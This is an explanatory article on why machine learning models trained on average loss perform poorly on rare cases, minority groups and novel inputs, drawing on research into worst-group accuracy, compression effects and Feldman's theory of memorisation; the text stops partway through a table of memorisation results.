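# Training for average performance: why statistical models fail on rare, minority and novel inputs

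## What training on average loss asks of a model

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. To build a program that finds broken hips on X-rays, a hospital collects thousands of images, asks radiologists to label each one, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The adjustable numbers inside the model are its parameters. A simple model has a handful and a large language model has billions, but training either one means searching for parameter values that do well on the examples.

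The loss is a penalty for a single prediction. It is zero or close to zero when the prediction is right, and larger the further off it is. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a quantity, such as a drug dose, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Most training consists of making the average loss over all the training examples small, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Developers then report the model's accuracy, which is also an average, on a test set of examples that were kept out of training but usually come from the same source.

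A low average loss is what a user should want if future cases arrive in the same proportions as the training examples and all mistakes are equally serious. But both conditions often fail, and the average loss can be very low even when errors are concentrated in a small part of the data.

### Each group counts in proportion to its size

Call any identifiable part of the data a group if its error can be measured separately: a class of object, a population, a language, a kind of situation. The average loss R then splits exactly into a sum over groups:

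R = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + pₖRₖ

Here p₁ is the share of examples in group 1, and R₁ is the group error, the average loss on those examples alone. The formula is exact, and it weights each group's error by that group's share of the data.

The same weights govern the process of training. A model improves in small steps, and the gradient is the direction of each step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, show that the gradient also splits into one term per group, each multiplied by that group's share. Their case is the automated marking of school science answers in California, where high-scoring answers by pupils still learning English made up less than 1% of all responses. Corrections that would help the model recognise a good answer in a learner's English therefore carry less than a hundredth of the weight. (Their pull can exceed that fraction for a while, because a group with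 large errors usually has a large gradient of its own.)

Two imaginary models show what the weighting does. Group A supplies 95% of the cases and group B the other 5%.

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98% | 60% | 96.1% |
| Model 2 | 97% | 75% | 95.9% |

Model 2 is fifteen points more accurate on B and one point less accurate on A, yet its overall accuracy is lower. A point on A changes the overall figure by 0.95 points and a point on B changes it by 0.05, so model 2 would need a nineteen-point lead on B, or 79% accuracy, to match model 1. Over ten thousand cases, model 1 makes 390 mistakes and model 2 makes 410. Choosing model 1 avoids twenty mistakes overall but adds 75 among the 500 cases in B.

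Whether that trade-off is a bad one depends on how harmful the mistakes are, which is a value judgment. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) treats the weight on each group as a choice for whoever commissions the model. If a group makes up 90% of the population, a weight of 0.9 is the natural default, but a planner who does not want the smaller group overshadowed can set both weights to 0.5. With equal weights, the two models above score 79% and 86%, which reverses their ranking.

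A model's errors can also change each group's share of the training data. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) simulated a service that retrains on whichever users remain. Two groups started at equal size, and the model had similar, high accuracy on both. Chance fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, so the next model fitted it slightly worse and more of its members quit. After 500 rounds, almost none were left. The simulation assumes that people leave in proportion to the errors they encounter, so it shows that this feedback loop is possible, but not how quickly a real service would enter one.

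### Rare cases, minority groups and novel inputs

Models perform poorly on rare cases, minority groups and novel inputs for different reasons, though discussions tend to treat the three as one problem. A rare case has few training examples in absolute terms. A minority group is a set of people, or a language, that makes up a small share of the data. It may still have many examples, and it may need different predictions from the majority. A novel input has no close examples in the training data.

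A group that makes up a small share of the training data can still contain many examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, list the smallest group in most of the twelve data sets they study. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 images, or 1.2% of the training data. In MIMIC-CXR, a large set of chest X-rays, it has 7,846 images, or 2.6%. The two groups have roughly similar weights in the average loss, but the MIMIC-CXR group has 140 times as many images to learn from. A third data set, NICO++, has a group with no training images. That group contributes nothing to the training loss, so the loss doesn't directly constrain the model's behaviour on it, and performance depends on how well patterns from other groups carry over.

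Two groups can also need different predictions from the same record. In lending, as Fallah and colleagues point out, the relation between an applicant's record and the risk of default can differ between groups, partly because credit scores are a noisier signal for people whom lenders have historically underserved. Even a million more records from the minority would only make the estimate of that difference more precise, not remove the difference.

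These categories overlap in practice. A question about local tenancy law in a language with few speakers may belong to all three. The distinctions still matter when choosing a remedy. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with twenty algorithms and found that existing methods helped with some kinds of mismatch between training and use but did little for others.

### Noise, bias and variance

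*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) provides the most useful tool for finding out why a model scores low on a group. It takes a decomposition that statisticians had long applied to whole data sets and applies it to each group separately.

Suppose that a developer could repeat the whole of training many times, each time with a fresh training set of the same size from the same population. For any one input there would be a best possible prediction given the recorded information, a typical prediction (the average or majority vote of all those models), and the scattered predictions of the individual models. Noise is the loss that even the best possible prediction incurs, because cases with identical records can turn out differently. Bias is the loss of the typical prediction measured against the best one. Variance is the average loss of the individual models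 measured against the typical one. Then, for each group,

group error = noise + bias + variance

and the gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, in bias and in variance. For squared error this is a plain sum. For right-or-wrong scoring the terms carry signs, since a model that strays from a typical answer that happens to be wrong will, with only two answers available, be right.

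Training cannot remove noise. Chen and colleagues studied the task of predicting from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One method of estimating the noise put it between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, because education, age and marital status left more about men's incomes undetermined. Another method in the same study put it below about 4% for both sexes, so the estimates are uncertain. Reducing the noise requires measuring something new about each person, since a larger model or more records with the same columns would not help. Without new information, the only way to equalize error rates is to add bias or variance to the best possible predictor, which makes some people's predictions worse.

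Variance comes from having too few examples for the complexity of the model. In the same income task, the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model classed as low earners) shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Chen and colleagues estimated from the shape of the curve that a gap of about four percentage points, which must be due to noise or bias, would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

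Bias can come from a compromise between groups. If the true relation slopes upwards for one group and downwards for another, a single straight line cannot fit both, and the line that minimises average loss lies closer to the larger group. Bias can also arise without such a compromise, when a training procedure repeatedly settles on a poor rule for the rare group even though the model could represent a better rule for everybody. *No Subclass Left Behind*, by Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, gives a toy example in which accuracy on a rare kind of case falls towards zero as its share of the data shrinks, although another boundary of the same simple form would classify nearly all cases correctly, including the rare ones.

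Only the compromise is strictly a trade-off, in which a gain for one group requires a loss for another. Fallah and colleagues represent it as a frontier, the set of models that can't be improved for one group without harming the other or widening the gap between them. Noise affects the shape of the frontier, which no choice of model can shift. Variance keeps a real model short of the frontier, but the shortfall shrinks as the samples grow, so better data about group B need not harm group A. On a fixed budget, though, collecting more examples from one group means collecting fewer from the other. Fallah and colleagues also show that limited data can raise overall loss slightly while raising one group's loss by more and lowering the other's.

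The two imaginary models don't prove that there is a trade-off between the groups, because the table lists only two options. If the 60% on group B comes from a shortage of examples, a third model with 98% on A and 75% on B may be possible. If it comes from the groups needing opposite answers, there may be no such model.

Group size alone is a poor guide to which of these is at work. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes on 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients made up 3.4% of them but had the lowest error of the five groups, lower than White patients, who made up 70.8%. A group's share of the data determines how much its error counts in the average, but the size of that error also depends on other things, including how hard the group's cases are. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025)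 shows that a gap between groups can disappear when the comparison controls for another variable whose distribution differs between them.

### Worst-group accuracy and unlabelled groups

Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy alongside the average. This is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, which is 60% for model 1 and 75% for model 2. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports average and worst-group accuracy for standard neural networks on three data sets. In each data set, some incidental feature accompanies the right answer in most training examples.

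| Data set and task | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA: hair colour in celebrity photographs | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 1,521 of 206,175 (it follows, and there is a negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

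The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples in every group. They had enough capacity to fit all the data, so they did not fit the large groups at the expense of the small ones. The gaps appeared only on new examples, which makes it hard to explain every weakness by how much each group counts in the average loss. Once a network's training loss is nearly zero in every group, the average loss and the worst-group loss are almost the same, and performance on new examples depends on which patterns the network used to fit the training data.

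Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when groups are small. If a model is right on 24 of 30 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Yang and colleagues also found that methods that raise worst-group accuracy can lower worst-case precision, which is the smallest share of correct predictions for any predicted class. Calculating worst-group accuracy also requires a list of groups.

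Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets within a labelled class. They examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 means that every diseased image ranks above every healthy one and 0.5 is guesswork. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and noticed that many lacked a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated. The model was weakest on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

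Group labels are often missing because labelling is expensive and because the designers of a data set record only what they think to ask about, such as whether a patient has a collapsed lung. Hashimoto and colleagues note that online services often do not ask users for sensitive personal details. Labels for single variables can also miss groups defined by a combination of variables. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) found that errors in predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin varied sharply across combinations of age and race, in ways that neither variable revealed alone.

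Searching for the missing groups sometimes works. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an algorithm to cluster the collapsed-lung images by their internal representation in the model. It separated a high-error cluster in which 17% of patients had drains from a low-error cluster in which 84% did. The same method found nothing comparable on X-rays of limbs. Li and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of groups. An auditor chooses some attributes and a minimum size, say 5% of the population, and the method estimates the average loss on the worst-served subpopulation of at least that size that those attributes can define. The auditor still has to choose the attributes, and can't choose one that nobody recorded, such as whether a patient had a chest drain.

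## Groups that need different answers from one model

An unrecorded attribute is a problem for training as well as auditing. If two groups need different answers but nothing in the input distinguishes them, a model has to give both the same answer. The average loss then determines how closely that answer fits each group.

### One number for two groups

The simplest such model outputs a single number, a, for everybody. Suppose that the right answer is 0 for group A, which supplies 90% of the cases, and 1 for group B, which supplies the other 10%. With squared error, the loss is a² on every case in A and (1 − a)² on every case in B, so

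average loss = 0.9a² + 0.1(1 − a)²

The slope of this curve is 2a − 0.2, which is zero at a = 0.1.

| Answer a | Error on A | Error on B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Training on average loss therefore gives an answer of 0.1 and leaves B with 81 times A's error. An answer of 0.5 makes the errors equal, but it multiplies A's error by 25 and nearly triples the average. An answer of 0.2 is a milder compromise. It has the same average loss as an answer of 0, which ignores B, but B's error is about a third lower. If the loss is the plain distance from the right answer instead of its square, the average is 0.1 + 0.8a, which is lowest at a = 0, so B's cases have no influence on the answer.

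As a moves from 0 to 1, the pairs of group errors trace a curve on which √(error on A) + √(error on B) = 1. Any move along the curve that helps one group hurts the other, and any answer below 0 or above 1 is worse for both groups than the nearer end of the curve, so the curve is the frontier for this problem. Near any answer a, a small increase in error on A reduces error on B by (1 − a)/a times as much, which is nine times as much at 0.1 and the same amount at 0.5. The average error is lowest where this ratio equals the ratio of the group sizes, nine to one. A developer who gives A a weight of w instead of 0.9 gets the answer 1 − w. Changing the weight moves the answer along the frontier, so it can't reduce both groups' errors at once.

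### When the conflict disappears

If the record also includes a column g, which is 0 for members of A and 1 for members of B, the model can output a + bg. With a = 0 and b = 1, both errors are zero and the frontier shrinks to a single point, so the conflict came from leaving group membership out of the record.

Recording which group each case belongs to isn't always enough. Suppose that each case also has a measurement x, and the right answer is x for A and −x for B. A model of the form a + bx + cg includes the group g but has the same slope for both groups, so it can't fit both. It also needs a term for the product of g and x. In the earlier decomposition, B's error is noise when the record lacks g, and bias when the record has g but the model is too simple to use it.

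Real inputs often identify the group imperfectly. Suppose a cue identifies the right group 90% of the time in both A and B. The cases that look like B are then half A and half B, because a tenth of the large group contains as many cases as nine-tenths of the small one. The answer that minimises average loss is 0.5 for those cases and about 0.01 for the rest. B's error falls from 0.81 to 0.32, while A's rises from 0.01 to 0.025 because the members of A that look like B now get an answer of 0.5. The average error falls from 0.09 to 0.055.

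### Larger models and minority groups

Models with more parameters have more capacity, so they should be better able to treat groups separately. Much of the apparent disagreement among studies on whether size helps minority groups comes from differences in the tasks researchers gave their models.

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied two groups with the same distribution of inputs but different rules linking inputs to answers. An input therefore gives no clue to its group, and no model can fit both rules. Their model computes many fixed random features from each input, and training only chooses how to combine them. They derived a formula for the minority's error in very large problems and plotted it. Once the features outnumbered the training examples, adding more features lowered the minority's error or left it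 unchanged, for every group share and every degree of disagreement between the rules that they plotted. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that size "always improves" minority performance, but they observed the trend in the plotted curves and did not prove it.

Even here, extra parameters don't remove the compromise. The prediction with the lowest average loss is still a blend of the two rules, weighted by group size, just as 0.1 was a blend of 0 and 1. More features can make the fitted model more accurate and less sensitive to noise in the training answers, but they can't show who belongs to which group. Maity and colleagues warn practitioners not to rely on larger models as a remedy, since the minority's error stays large. They also report exceptions in which larger models did worse on the minority. This happened in plain linear models with little noise, and in classification when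 the two groups' rules pointed more than 90 degrees apart.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested how depth and width affect worst-group performance in real networks trained on average loss, without group labels. The tests used Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two tasks based on CelebA photographs. Among networks already trained on another data set, larger ones did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a 152-layer network was about 18% lower than that of an 18-layer one. Size made no clear difference on the CelebA tasks. Networks that started from random parameters got neither better nor worse as their size increased.

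Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that increasing model size did raise worst-group error on two of the same data sets. They used group labels to weight each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, where blond men are the rare group, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wider networks had a lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among large ones.

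The small networks couldn't fit every training example. Reweighting increased the penalty for mistakes on blond men, which pushed these networks towards features that worked for every group. A large network can fit all the examples whatever their weights, so the weights have little effect on what it learns. (For large linear models, reweighted and ordinary training lead to the same solution.) Extra parameters therefore removed a benefit of reweighting. Without reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every network size, which is consistent with Pham and colleagues' results.

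Sagawa and colleagues propose that large networks fit the rare examples in a way that fails on new ones because training favours whichever rule leaves the fewest examples to memorise one by one. They simulated 3,000 examples with a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer for most examples but is not the reason for it. The shortcut was right 90% of the time, so a rule based on it leaves 300 examples to memorise. The genuine features were much noisier. By a calculation from the simulation's settings, even the best rule based on them gets about 16% of cases wrong, which leaves about 480 to memorise. Large models used the shortcut, and their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the shortcut was right only half the time, relying on it would have left 1,500 examples to memorise, and the larger models had the lowest worst-group error.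 Discarding examples from the larger groups in CelebA and Waterbirds until all groups were the same size had a similar effect, and larger models then did better both on average and on the worst group.

Maity's groups need different answers to the same input. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a bird's label doesn't depend on the background, so a single function could classify every group correctly, and a model's weak results on birds in unusual places are not a necessary consequence of its good results elsewhere. The harm from model size that Sagawa and colleagues measured depends on a large majority, a shortcut that is less noisy than the genuine features, and a comparison with small models that reweighting had already helped, so it is not evidence that larger models are generally worse for minorities. Still, giving up a shortcut may lower average performance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional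 Regression* (2025) proves, for a class of regression models, a trade-off between reliance on the shortcut and loss on test data that resemble the training data.

### Features that share a representation

Limited capacity can also hurt rare cases even when groups don't need different answers. In a neural network of width m, each feature of the input, such as a word or a concept, corresponds to a direction in an m-dimensional space. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more fit if they may overlap slightly. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. When two directions overlap, however, the presence of one feature partly activates the other.

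*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this problem in a toy model trained to compress a long list of features into a few dimensions and reconstruct it with the lowest average squared error. Some features occurred far more often than others. Under settings that discourage superposition, the model stored the most frequent features almost perfectly and dropped the rest, which mainly accounted for its loss. Under settings that encourage superposition, it stored every feature, but the rarer ones overlapped more, while the most frequent had directions close to right angles to each other. The number of well-separated directions grew roughly as m²/2, where m is the model's width, which gives about 5,000 at a width of 100 and 500,000 at a width of 1,000.

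It is less clear whether rare features are affected this way in real language models. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, as in the toy model, but an average over all tokens can't show whether the rare ones overlap more. They also note that m²/2 exceeds the number of tokens in these models, so there may be room to keep even rare tokens well apart, though a model must represent many concepts besides tokens. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, cite the work as demonstrating that interference disproportionately affects rare features. The toy model supports that claim, but the measurements on language models don't show whether it holds for them.

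### What compression removes

Compression is a more direct test because it reduces a model's capacity and lets researchers see what gets worse. Pruning sets a share of the parameters to zero. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Developers use both to run models on cheaper hardware, and they usually judge the result by its average accuracy or loss.

Information theory gives a reason to expect uneven damage. When bits are limited, the best code gives them to the strongest signals and gives none to signals below a threshold, which rises as the number of bits falls. *QuantiBias* (2026) applies this result to argue that behaviours training rarely reinforced would be lost first. The argument assumes, but does not show, that these behaviours leave weaker signals in the parameters.

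Early evidence came from *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019), which trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the change in 637 classes differed significantly from the overall change. Some classes gained relative to the average, though the losses were larger than the gains. Storing the parameters in 8 bits lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and the change in between 119 and 144 classes differed significantly from the overall change. These counts overstate the effect somewhat, since a test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. ImageNet's classes are also fairly similar in size, so the affected classes were not necessarily rare. Human reviewers found that about 20%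 of the images most sensitive to pruning had wrong or inadequate labels, compared with 9% of the others.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) looked at groups of people instead of classes, using the CelebA task of recognising blond hair. Pruning 95% of the parameters lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The rate at which the model wrongly labelled men as blond rose by 49.5% in relative terms, compared with 6.3% for women, which Hooker and colleagues connect to the scarcity of blond men in the training images. The absolute increases were small, from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to 4.4% for women. The model also failed to recognise blond hair more often, by about five percentage points among blond men and eight among blond women. Total error rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The damage was most clearly uneven among men, with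 error rising by 49% for older men and 8% for younger ones.

In language models, the effect of low precision on rare facts depends heavily on model size and the number of bits. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 compressed models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per parameter, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20% to 67% of the definitions they had previously got right. Most models above about 3 billion parameters lost little, and a common 4-bit format did no measurable damage to any model with at least 1 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss was 67% at 1.5 billion parameters and 4% at 7 billion. The loss was greater for rare words than for common words in all eight small models tested on both, and significantly so in six. One small model could no longer define "dirge", a mournful song, but still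 used it in a grammatical sentence, "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

The pattern fits the idea that a larger model has spare capacity, but compression doesn't always harm rare items most. Singh and colleagues cite a study by Wu and co-workers (2026) of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in which compression harmed answers about popular people and things more than answers about obscure ones. Those models are in the size range where Singh and colleagues found little damage to rare words, and the popularity of a subject differs from the frequency of a word.

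Training a language model with low-precision arithmetic can slow its learning of rare facts while hardly affecting its average loss. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small language models on invented biographies, each of which appeared between 1 and 256 times. With simulated 4-bit arithmetic, a model needed 1.32 times as many exposures to a fact to recall it as well as a 16-bit model did, although its loss was only about 0.5% higher. When the biographies made up a small part of ordinary web text, the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures, and its loss was 2% higher.

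The group sum explains how a substantial delay can produce such a small difference in loss. In the version with biographies alone, Lu and Zhang divided the people into nine equal groups, each seen twice as often as the one before. The most frequent group supplied half of the tokens that state facts, and the top two supplied three-quarters. Both models saw those facts many times, so a delay hardly changed the loss on them. The delay mattered for facts with fewer exposures, which contributed little to the average. A modified 4-bit method closed 60% of the gap in loss but only 42% of the gap in exposures. Lu and Zhang trace much of the effect to noise in the training steps, so it differs somewhat from a shortage of storage. Their models had at most about 100 million parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

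Results for languages are mixed. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) reports that Japanese and French stayed close to their original scores after quantisation, while Zulu and several Indian languages with little training data started lower and fell furthest. Those scores come from automatic tests, which can miss damage that people notice. In a 2024 study by Marchisio and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues cite, automatic tests found an average loss of 1.7% in Japanese after compression, and human judges found 16%. By contrast, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title for the same family of formats that Singh and colleagues tested. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) found no simple ranking of languages. One small model lost 11.4% on Arabic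 and 3.9% on Hindi, while another held up on Arabic but had scored below chance on Hindi even before compression.

Part of the variation may come from the text developers use to decide how to round the parameters. Many quantisation methods run a small sample of text through the model and choose the rounding that preserves its behaviour on that sample. The mixture of groups in the sample therefore influences where the rounding errors fall. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) reports that, in a model with 8 billion parameters, a multilingual sample gave the lowest average perplexity over ten languages. Perplexity rises with the average loss, so lower is better.

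Language is another group that can be identified from the input, so a developer can give each language some parameters of its own. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, found that 3-bit quantisation of models with fewer than 4 billion parameters raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Thomas then added a small correction for each language, equal to 0.12% of the model's parameters. The corrections reversed 70% to 83% of the increase in perplexity in languages with non-Latin scripts, but recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a test of general knowledge. A single correction of the same size, shared by all languages, came within 3 to 9 points of the separate ones on the languages least like English, so most of the recovery did not require separate corrections.

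## Rare cases and the shortage of examples

Even when a model has ample capacity and no groups conflict, it may fail on a rare kind of case because the training set has too few examples of it. Suppose one case in n is of a particular kind, and a developer collects n cases at random. Each draw misses that kind with probability 1 − 1/n, so the whole sample misses it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for any large n. The chance of exactly one example is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. A disease that affects one patient in 50,000 is therefore absent from more than a third of random samples of 50,000 patients, and a disease ten times rarer is absent from about 90%.

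These gaps can noticeably affect the average error because rare kinds often make up a significant share of all cases. Under Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts, the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i, so the hundredth item is a hundredth as common as the top one. With 50,000 kinds, the most common supplies nearly 9% of cases and the rarest about one in 570,000. In a sample of 50,000 cases, only about 4,400 kinds have an expected count of at least one. The other 45,600 or so together supply 21% of all cases. Such a distribution has a long tail, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points out that image and text data often have long tails, even within a single class. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species, seen close up, in foliage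 or against the sky, and some of those combinations are rare.

### Estimating what the sample missed

A developer can estimate how much is missing without a list of all the kinds. A singleton is a kind of case that appears exactly once in the training data. A kind with frequency p is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected share of singletons in the sample:

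expected share of singletons = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

probability that the next case is of an unseen kind = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

The two sums are almost equal, because the extra factor of 1 − p is close to 1 for any kind rare enough to be missed. The share of singletons therefore estimates the total weight of everything the sample lacks. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 8,500 of 50,000 medical records each describe a condition found in no other record, then about 17% of future patients will have a condition that the data set lacks. (The same count appears in a bound on how often language models hallucinate, that is, produce plausible but false statements.)

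A sample of 50,000 from the Zipf distribution above has about that many singletons. Doubling the sample would reduce the unseen share from 17% to about 12%, and increasing it tenfold would reduce the share to about 2.4%. These figures assume the number of kinds stays at 50,000. If new kinds keep appearing, the unseen share falls more slowly.

### Why accurate models memorise

Feldman used this kind of distribution to explain why accurate models tend to fit nearly every training example, including odd and mislabelled ones. Textbooks had long treated this as a fault, on the grounds that a model storing individual examples has not found the general pattern.

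His definition of memorisation compares models trained with and without a given example:

memorisation of example i = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

The memorisation score compares probabilities because training involves randomness. If models give a photograph its recorded label 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 15% of the time when it isn't, its score is 0.8. A typical photograph scores close to zero, because models can learn to predict its label from the other examples. The average score over the training set is almost exactly the gap between a model's accuracy on its training examples and its accuracy on new ones.

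In the simplest version of Feldman's model, the data are a mixture of N kinds, or subpopulations, and every case of a given kind has the same correct label. The learning algorithm may have a general idea of how frequencies are distributed, such as Zipf's law, but it has no information about which kinds are common except the sample. The best strategy is to give every kind in the sample the label observed there and to guess the likeliest label for the rest. Feldman proves that any other strategy pays a price:

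expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a kind and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a kind with frequency α appears exactly once, so τ₁ is the average true frequency of kinds seen exactly once. A model that mislabels such a kind will, on average, get a share τ₁ of future cases wrong.

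Feldman's main numerical example has 50,000 kinds with Zipf frequencies, 50,000 training examples and ten equally common classes. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/n, which is less than 1/n because many singletons come from kinds much rarer than one in 50,000 that turned up by chance. About 8,500 of the examples (17%) are singletons. An algorithm that ignores them has to guess their labels and gets nine-tenths wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error (0.9 × 8,500 × 0.47/50,000). The lowest achievable error with this sample is about 15%, since 17% of future cases belong to unseen kinds and nine-tenths of the guesses on those will be wrong. Memorising the singletons reduces the error from about 22% to that minimum.

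The argument depends on the fact that one example can't show how common its kind is. Feldman also considers a yes-or-no task in which half of all cases come from unusual kinds, each with frequency 1/n, and half from negligible kinds, each with frequency 1/n². A sample of 50,000 would contain about 9,200 singletons from the unusual kinds and nearly 25,000 from the negligible ones. Learning the label of an unusual kind prevents 50,000 times as many future errors as learning the label of a negligible one, but singletons of both sorts appear just once in the sample. An algorithm with access to the true frequencies could skip the negligible kinds with almost no loss of accuracy. Without those frequencies, it has to memorise both sorts, even though nearly three-quarters of the singletons it memorises are practically useless. Feldman calculates that fitting only half of the data in this example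 gives an error more than 13 percentage points above the optimum.

This effect comes from kinds with frequencies near 1/n, and a Zipf distribution has many of them. A large number of singletons isn't enough to produce the effect. Feldman proves that if every kind is either much more common or much rarer than 1/n, ignoring the singletons adds almost no error.

A larger sample would remove this error, so none of it is noise in the sense of the earlier decomposition. For a kind with frequency 1/n, the error is mostly variance. If a developer repeated training on fresh samples, 63% of them would include the kind, so the typical prediction would be right and a minority of models would differ from it. For a kind ten times rarer, about 90% of the samples would lack it. The typical prediction would then be a guess based on other kinds, and a wrong guess would count as bias at that sample size.

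### When memorising stops helping

The theorem assumes that an algorithm can't work out the label of one kind from the labels of the others. The 15% figure comes from the extreme case in which the algorithm has to guess among ten classes for any kind it hasn't seen. Real kinds resemble one another, so a model that has seen many birds may recognise a species it has never seen as a bird. The numbers therefore illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the error on any real data set.

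The result is weaker but still holds when some labels are wrong. Fitting a singleton's recorded label is the best choice as long as that label is more likely to be right than any alternative. The error added by not fitting it is proportional to the margin between the probability that the recorded label is right and the probability that the next most likely label is. When labels are so unreliable that this margin disappears, memorising a singleton no longer helps. Memorising a wrong label on an example of a common kind can even do harm, because the model would have learned the right answer from the other examples of that kind.

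Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so memorising one is useful only if it changes the predictions for similar photographs. Feldman calls this effect coupling. The bound is proportional to the coupling's strength, and with no coupling, fitting the training set would not affect future errors. He proves that coupling is strong for some high-dimensional linear classifiers, and argues that neural networks probably have some too. But a network can also fit rare examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones, as Sagawa and colleagues' networks did on Waterbirds.

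### Testing the theory on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether real networks benefit from memorised examples in this way. Removing one example at a time from a set of 50,000 and retraining often enough to measure the effect would take millions of training runs, so they instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Comparing the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it gave an estimate of the example's memorisation score. The same comparison showed the example's influence on each test image, meaning how much more often networks got that image right when the example was in their training set.

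In ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The memorised images were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and labelling mistakes, as the theory predicts. The modest difference in accuracy loss is also consistent with many of the memorised images being useless.

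Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image of the same class, where training on the first raised the chance of classifying the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| Data set | Pairs found | Test images in a pair | Test images that depended on one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
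| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

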